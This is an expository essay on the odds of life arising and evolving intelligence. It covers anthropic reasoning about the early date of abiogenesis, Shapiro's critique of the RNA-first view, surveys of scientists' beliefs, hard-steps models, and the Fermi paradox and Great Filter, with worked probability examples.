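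But the window may need to be shorter than 4.5 billion years. Suppose intelligence takes about 4 billion years to evolve and a planet stays habitable for about 5 billion. Then observers can evolve only on planets where life began in the first billion years. With *W* at 1 billion years, the density for the slow rate rises to 1, and the advantage of the fast rate drops below 2 to 1. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Observers exist only where the conditions for them were met, so they would find that life began early on their own planet even if it usually begins late.

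The date of life's origin also cannot distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion, because when λ is very small the density is 1/*W* whatever λ's exact value.

### The argument over one data point

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we can learn almost nothing about the chance of abiogenesis from the mere existence of life on Earth. Whitmire (2025) sets out the reasoning in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*. By Bayes' theorem, evidence should change our opinion only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Anyone who asks how easily life begins must live on a planet where it did, whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. The probability of finding life on our own planet is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so finding it should not change our opinion.

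How early life began on Earth looked like better evidence of how often life begins than the mere fact that it began here. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, recount that Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis found strong evidence in 2002 that life begins at a fast rate, but that most of it came from their prior, the probabilities they assigned before looking at the evidence. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner made the same criticism in 2012, and their analysis showed that the prior dominated the result.

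To see how strong this effect is, suppose someone considers rates from 10⁻¹² to 100 origins per billion years and gives each factor of ten the same probability. Rates above 1 then have a 14% probability before any geological evidence is considered. Learning that life started at 0.2 billion years raises this to 38% if *W* is 4.5 billion years, but leaves it at about 14% if *W* is 1 billion. Someone who instead spreads probability evenly over the rates themselves gives rates above 1 a 99% probability before considering that evidence.

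Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, objects that Spiegel and Turner did not estimate the pace of abiogenesis and the pace of later evolution together, although the selection effect links them. He considers the two together, and he compares a fast origin with a slow one instead of estimating the rate. For Earth's dates, the odds in favour of a fast origin are at least *T*/(2*t*), where *T* is the lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and *t* is the delay before the first evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3.8 to 1, and possible traces of life in carbon from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. Dating LUCA to 4.2 billion years ago gives 13 to 1, which is above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence.

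Kipping adds that the LUCA date is recent and may prove wrong, and that his result does not mean life is common, because planets with conditions like Earth's could be very rare. Another concern is that his formula treats intelligence as a single random event that could come soon after life begins. If intelligence always took 3.7 billion years to appear, a slow origin would have to fall within the first 1.6 billion years, and a rough version of his comparison would give odds of about 8 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. Even with the 13 to 1 result, someone who started out a thousand to one against a fast origin would still be 77 to one against it.

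Whitmire disputes Carter's first step. He says life on Earth is old evidence, so we should ask how probable it was before it happened. He compares this with a person's conception: you exist whether or not your parents used contraception, but your existence is still a reason to think they didn't. He then argues that the time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two times are unlikely to be similar. As an example of how rarely such times are close, he notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. Abiogenesis should therefore take either much less time than the habitable period, making life on Earth nearly certain, or much more, making its probability less than one in ten. If both options are equally probable at first, the probability of the fast one rises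 above 0.91 once we take life on Earth into account.

The calculation works for a planet chosen in advance, which Earth was not. If life began on only one planet in a trillion, any intelligent beings who evolved there and followed Whitmire's steps would wrongly conclude that life begins easily. Whitmire concedes that, because of this selection effect, life's early start on Earth proves nothing on its own.

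In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) asks whether chemistry could have produced the first cell in the time available. He estimates that a simple first cell contained about a billion bits of information, based mostly on the compressed size of the computer code for a simulated bacterium. Accumulating that much over 500 million years requires only 2 bits a year. He estimates that the chemical soup could supply about 100 bits a second, so even a very wasteful process would succeed if it kept making progress.

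If progress often reverses, life takes far longer to begin. For a process that keeps its direction for a time *τ*, Endres's formula gives a wait of (500 million years)²/(2*τ*). With a *τ* of one year, that is about 10¹⁷ years, or ten million times the age of the universe. To finish in 500 million years, *τ* has to be 250 million years. An early start can therefore look as puzzling as it is reassuring, since it leaves chemistry less time. Endres calls nearly all his inputs highly uncertain, and a billion bits is probably far too many for the first living thing. He also leaves open the old suggestion that another civilization seeded the Earth. His sources include the minimal cell from Venter's institute, which has 473 genes, 149 of which had functions unknown to biologists.

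Brewer and colleagues imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask how probable it is both that she exists and that she is the one picked from among all observers. A universe with more life has more chances of containing Alice, but she is then a smaller share of its observers, and the two effects cancel. She learns from existing only that the chance of observers arising on a suitable planet is probably not much below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of such planets in the universe. Without the picking step, Alice could spend her whole life in a jail cell and still conclude with 99.9% probability that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, which seems far too much to learn from so little evidence.

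They also find that the early date favours fast rates only weakly and does not rule out very slow ones. They take the delay to be 0.5 billion years, which lowers the 8 to 1 ratio calculated above to about 3 to 1. Their model assumes that the number of observers on a planet does not depend on when life began there, which they admit may be unrealistic. If life that starts late has no time to evolve intelligence, the early date is even weaker evidence for fast rates.

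Most of this disagreement is about what we have observed. Whitmire takes the observation to be that life began on this particular planet, which would be surprising if life were rare. Carter and Brewer and colleagues take it to be that observers find themselves where life began, which is unsurprising as long as life began somewhere. Kipping's disagreement with Spiegel and Turner is narrower. He reports how far the dates should shift our opinion, while they stress the opinion we end up with, which depends on the one we started with. Carter's side has the stronger argument in the first dispute, and both sides of the second can be right.

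### Shapiro's objection

At the 2007 gathering, where Venter was one of his questioners, the chemist Robert Shapiro tried to work out the chance of life beginning directly from chemistry rather than from statistics. He had spent decades studying how DNA breaks down. Many researchers think that life began with RNA, a relative of DNA that can both carry information and speed up reactions. Shapiro thought this absurd. He compared the chance formation of RNA to scooping letters from a heap of Scrabble sets in every language, throwing them on a lawn and finding that they spelled "To be or not to be, that is the question". Natural selection could not help, because it needs something that already copies itself.

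With the English alphabet alone, the odds against those 30 letters are about 3 × 10⁴² to 1. The comparison assumes that only one sentence will do, but nobody knows how many RNA sequences could copy themselves or how long they must be. The required length greatly affects the odds. RNA has four letters, so one copy of every possible 40-letter strand would weigh about 26 kilograms, which a pond could hold. One copy of every 100-letter strand would weigh as much as 44 million Suns.

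Shapiro considered even this too generous, because it assumes that the letters already exist. He said that nobody had found a nucleotide, the building block of RNA, in any natural source apart from life. Meteorites contain mostly the smallest organic molecules, and ribose, the sugar in RNA, lasts only an hour or two in water. He complained that chemists who made progress towards RNA had used pure, off-the-shelf ingredients.

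He preferred to start with a disordered mixture of small molecules. In his account, the mixture sits in some kind of compartment beside a source of energy, such as minerals that readily give up electrons. If releasing the energy requires a cycle of reactions, the cycle draws in material from the side reactions around it. When a change in temperature or acidity blocks one step, the reactions may take another route. A droplet that splits in two passes on its mixture of molecules, so it can reproduce and evolve without a genetic molecule.

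Shapiro argued that Earth may be the only place where life ever began if it has to begin with RNA, but that if small molecules are enough, the universe "may be rich with start-ups", with perhaps dozens or hundreds on Earth alone. The second possibility gives Venter's "millions of origins" the support it needed. Venter had heard this argument four years before he wrote the phrase, but it did not persuade him at the time. He told Shapiro that a theory without testable ideas is "no different than faith", and suggested that life might have come from elsewhere, which has a high probability "if life exists almost everywhere else". The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that life had to start somewhere.

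In response to the demand for a test, Shapiro proposed passing energy through simple mixtures, leaving them alone and seeing whether cycles appear. Until such an experiment gives a clear result, choosing between his two options is little more than picking a row from the table above.

### What scientists believe

Most scientists nevertheless agree with Venter about basic life. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, reports that 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that basic life probably exists beyond Earth. Fewer than 2% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The team had emailed 1,176 astrobiologists in February 2024, and 44.6% replied. Because astrobiologists might be biased towards believing in extraterrestrial life, the team also surveyed scientists in other fields. Of the 534 who answered, 88.4% agreed and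 2.4% strongly disagreed (against 0.4% of astrobiologists). Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

Expert agreement is usually good evidence because it tends to reflect many separate observations and failed attempts to disprove the claim, but these 1,055 scientists are all looking at the same single example of life. Vickers and colleagues use a scheme from the UN's climate panel that rates confidence by both the level of agreement and the strength of the evidence, and they settle on "moderate". One reviewer thought even that was too high, since the evidence was effectively zero. The team then asked four people at an astrobiology centre to score the evidence, and after about 20 minutes they gave it 7 out of 10. They were counting indirect evidence, but it's hard to see how that could justify such a high score.

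Vickers, Taylor and McMahon, in *Do aliens exist?*, describe that indirect evidence as the abundance of habitable places and the non-zero probability of life arising in them. A non-zero probability could be as small as one in a trillion. The majority view is still defensible because the statement concerns only life "somewhere in the universe". With 10¹⁹ suitable planets, the statement is likely to be true unless the chance of life arising on any one of them is below about one in 10¹⁹. A scientist could agree with it and still expect every other planet in the Milky Way to be lifeless.

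## From microbes to intelligence: the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Venter claims that microbes are common, that the universe is young, and that intelligent life will follow wherever there are microbes. If he is right, the galaxy should produce many civilizations, yet nobody has found a trace of one. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Venter mentions neither the paradox nor the Great Filter, a proposed explanation for it. But if his claims are judged by the reasoning of the economist Robin Hanson in *The Great Filter* (1998) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Where Are They?* (2008), the discovery he predicted would be bad news.

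### Does intelligence follow microbes?

In *We Are Unique* (2011), his answer to the Edge question, Gleiser does not name Venter but agrees that single-celled life probably exists beyond Earth. But he sees no reason to expect such life to lead to intelligence, by which he means self-aware minds that can develop advanced technology. Organisms can persist in their surroundings without being clever. Life on Earth became more complex through several transitions, and he thinks none of them was bound to happen. They include the change from simple cells (prokaryotes) to cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), the first multicellular bodies, and sexual reproduction.

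Gleiser also thinks Earth is special. It has a lasting, oxygen-rich atmosphere, a large moon that steadies its tilt, an ozone layer and magnetic field that block radiation, plate tectonics that regulate its temperature, and a calm star. This part of his case is weaker because, like Venter, he is generalizing from one planet, and nobody knows which of these features complex life needs. Even if each of these five features occurred independently on only one suitable planet in ten, about 1,000 of the galaxy's 100 million or so suitable planets would have them all. His better objection to Venter is that bacteria have thrived for billions of years without evolving into anything else.

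Gleiser gives no odds for the transitions. Carter tried to infer something about them from dates, in the same 1983 work as his argument about abiogenesis. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains his reasoning. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifespan of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to live on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, and that we are one of the rare cases in which it evolved in time.

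Carter attributed the long wait to what researchers now call hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson illustrates the idea with a person who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each.

| Lock | Expected time to open it (hours) | Average time taken when all five open within the hour |
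|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

All five locks open within the one hour available only about once in 10,000 tries. In those rare cases, the five-dial lock takes no longer than the four-dial lock, although it is ten times harder, because a lock that usually needs 100 hours is about equally likely to open at any moment of that hour. Bostrom treats the 1.8 billion years between prokaryotes and eukaryotes as a sign of difficulty. A delay like that can help us tell a hard step from an easy one, but we can't tell from it how hard the step was.

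The model also predicts that hard steps will be roughly evenly spaced, with a similar stretch of time left after the last one. With *n* hard steps, the time left averages 1/(*n* + 1) of the planet's habitable period. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that Earth's biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which suggests between two and five hard steps. Hanson counted seven to nine from the fossil record, and thought an average wait of about 30 billion years for each could explain why the universe looks dead. If three steps this slow lie between microbes and intelligence, a planet with microbes and four billion habitable years left has about one chance in 2,800 of completing them.

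Mills and colleagues doubt that there are any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists tend to think such events improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but there are other explanations. Some lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a recognizable trace. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, so the evidence could easily have disappeared. The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from repeating it, by taking the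 available space or by changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life may have begun.

"A Reassessment of the 'Hard-Steps' Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life" offers a reason for the delay that Carter could not explain. If complex life had to wait for oxygen and other slow changes to Earth's surface, humans arrived late because the planet became suitable late. The paper does not claim to disprove the hard-steps model, and the even spacing of the five candidate steps fits that model fairly well. But its argument is the best support available for Venter's claim that intelligence "will" follow. It doesn't show that intelligence will follow "wherever" there are microbes, because those in an ocean under the ice of Europa might never get an oxygen-rich atmosphere. The argument also makes the Fermi paradox harder to solve,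 because if planets like Earth produce intelligence on a fairly regular schedule, the older ones should have produced it long ago.

### How young is the universe?

Sasselov pointed out that the universe is 14 billion years old and life on Earth about 4 billion, which makes them "almost peers". The universe is also still young, since the smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. But some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so other civilizations could have had a long head start.

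Bostrom estimates how long a civilization would need to reach every planet in the galaxy using self-replicating probes. Each probe would land, mine materials, build copies and send them on. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover it in a couple of million years, including stops. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need 20 million years. Even at that speed, a civilization that started a billion years before us could have crossed the galaxy 50 times. Lack of time alone could explain why nobody has arrived only if no civilization set out more than about 20 million years ago, which is 0.2% of the galaxy's age.

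Civilizations may prefer to stay at home, but Bostrom argues that this would explain their absence only if all of them did so permanently, since a single expanding civilization would be enough to fill the galaxy. Mills and colleagues note that most scientists who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the lack of success, because they have searched so little of the sky. The limited search is a good explanation for the lack of signals but a weaker one for the lack of visitors, although a small, inactive probe in the asteroid belt could easily have escaped notice.

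Venter could say that we are among the first technological civilizations, but he would need to explain why no others arose much earlier. A change that affected the whole galaxy at once could be the reason. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) mentions the "phase transition" hypothesis, that physical conditions have only recently allowed such civilizations to develop. A common version attributes the delay to gamma-ray bursts, explosions that may have sterilized planets more often in the past.

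In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors developed a more ambitious explanation, which starts from how early we seem to have appeared. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has produced it by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times longer than another has up to a trillion times the chance. Most intelligent life should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. To explain why we are here already, they propose that expanding civilizations will fill the universe and stop new ones from arising on the planets they take, so any civilization that evolves independently has to do so before then.

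They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and could reach us in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so their light reaches us only shortly before they do. But if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, we are not especially early, and there is much less for the model to explain.

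This model supports Venter's "young" but not his "wherever". It assumes hard steps, so most planets with microbes never produce intelligence, and expanding civilizations take over many planets that might have produced it later.

### Why life on Mars could be bad news

Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization visible across space: a suitable star system, something that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonization. As far as anyone can see, nothing around the roughly billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, or several must be improbable in combination. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

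Bostrom uses it to argue that we should hope to find Mars lifeless:

1. We have seen no sign of any extraterrestrial civilization.
2. The observable universe contains vast numbers of planets where one could have started, many of them much older than Earth.
3. If many civilizations had reached the stage of colonizing space, at least one would probably have spread far enough for us to notice.
4. So there is a Great Filter somewhere between a lifeless planet and a visible civilization.
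5. If it is behind us, we have already been lucky. If it is ahead of us, we will probably fail as nearly everyone else has.
6. If life began independently on Mars, it began twice in one solar system, so it has probably begun millions of times in the galaxy.
7. The origin of life would then be a much less likely place for the filter, which makes a filter ahead of us more likely.

Finding more complex life would be worse news, because it would show that more of the early steps are easy. Bostrom thinks the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page. Venter expected the discovery of many origins of life to affect every human, but he did not suggest that it might be a bad omen. Both men write of "millions" of origins.

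A future filter must stop almost every civilization, so Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes, which some would survive by luck. His candidates include nuclear war, an engineered germ, a permanent totalitarian regime and a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. But he infers too quickly that a future filter means we will probably go extinct. Hanson notes that if fast travel between stars is impossible, we could have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed. In that case, the filter would be ahead of us but would not kill anyone.

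The argument about Mars depends on life having arisen there independently. If Martian microbes descended from Earth's, or ours from theirs, we would still know of only one origin of life. In his answer to an earlier Edge question, *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), Venter wrote that life is ubiquitous and that life on Earth most likely came from elsewhere. If so, life might have begun only once, and its origin could still be extremely improbable. But the theory offers little reassurance about the later steps. If microbes live throughout the universe, then vast numbers of planets have passed the microbial stage without producing a visible civilization, however the microbes got there.

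### An example with three places for the filter

Suppose the filter lies in exactly one of three places. The second column of this table gives a probability for each place, only for illustration.

| Place of the filter | At first | After finding independent microbes on Mars | If intelligence also always follows microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin of life | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Between microbes and intelligence | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
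| In our future | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Discovering microbes that arose independently of life on Earth rules out the origin of life as the filter. The other two possibilities keep their ratio of three to one, so the probability that the filter is behind us becomes 0.75 and the probability that it is ahead becomes 0.25. The discovery therefore makes a future filter two and a half times as likely as before, though still less likely than a past one.

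Venter's claim that intelligence always follows microbes also rules out a filter between the two. That leaves a filter in our future, unless there is no filter and we are among the first. Suppose we had initially given this last possibility a 5% chance and reduced the others in proportion. After both eliminations, the probability of a future filter would be about 66%, and the probability that we are early about 34%. Venter's optimism about how easily intelligence evolves is therefore a reason to worry about our future. Gleiser's view that the transitions are unlikely is more reassuring, because it means the filter could be behind us.

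Finding no life on Mars would be only slightly good news. If Mars had a 20% chance of producing its own life, assuming the origin of life is not the filter, finding none would lower the probability of a future filter only from 10% to 8.7%.

Evidence from Earth could matter more. If the figures in the table don't already account for the dates of early life, Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a fast origin would lower the probability that the filter lies at the origin of life from 0.6 to about 0.10, and raise the probability that it lies in our future to about 0.22. That is almost as bad as finding the microbes. If planets like Earth are very rare, though, the filter could be the scarcity of suitable planets.

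### Does the silence tell us about our future?

Ruling out one place for the filter leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged only if the steps are independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested how much this assumption matters. They write the expected number of civilizations visible across the universe as *Npq*, where *N* is the number of potentially life-supporting planets (perhaps 10²²), *p* is the probability that a given planet produces a civilization like ours, and *q* is the probability that such a civilization becomes visible everywhere. Since we see none, *Npq* is probably not much above 1, so *pq* must be tiny. Evidence that *p* is large should then lower our estimate of *q*.

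They split *p* into the chance that simple life begins and the chance that it leads to a civilization, and tried several priors for these two chances and *q*. When the three were independent, finding simple life on another planet lowered the expected value of *q*, as Bostrom argued. But finding life raised it under a prior in which all three were always equal, as if some universes were generally good at producing complexity and others generally bad, because success at one step was evidence of success at the others.

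The good news in this last case is very small, since with *N* at 10²² their formula raises the expected *q* about a hundredfold, from about 2 in 10 billion to about 2 in 100 million. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme and think Bostrom's intuition still has some appeal. Still, the example shows that his conclusion depends on an assumption nobody can yet check about how the steps are related.

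Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, question whether the silence needs a special explanation. They attribute the paradox to multiplying single best guesses as though they were certain. In their example, the chance of intelligence arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Taking 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion, or about 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to have any value in its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, because several factors may be very small at once.

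They then used ranges meant to reflect what scientists know, with by far the widest for the origin of life. This gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. Accounting for it raised the chance to between 53% and 99.6%. The top of that range assumes that civilizations could have settled the galaxy and that we would have noticed.

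Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky gives us little reason to fear for our survival, because it mainly lowers our estimate of the most uncertain factor, how likely life is to originate. Their argument is strong today but would be much weaker if Venter's predicted discovery were made. They say their conclusion could change if uncertainty about the past steps fell below seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would remove most of that uncertainty, and the widest range left in their model would be the lifespan of civilizations, from 100 years to 10 billion.

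Haqq-Misra and colleagues look for an answer in planets around other stars. If a space telescope examined about 60 suitable planets and found no sign of life on any, we could be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such planets have detectable life. If it found life on all 60 but no sign of technology, we could be 95% confident that no more than 5% of planets with life have detectable technology. They think the second result would make it more likely that the filter lies in our future, though it could also lie in the later stages of evolution that led to us.

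Some people would celebrate finding many planets with technology, because it would suggest that civilizations can survive the dangers our technology poses. Hanson regards signals from other civilizations as bad news, because they would show that others had reached our stage without filling the universe. The first view concerns our survival and Hanson's concerns our chances of spreading to the stars, so a galaxy full of old civilizations that had never left home would be encouraging about the first and discouraging about the second.
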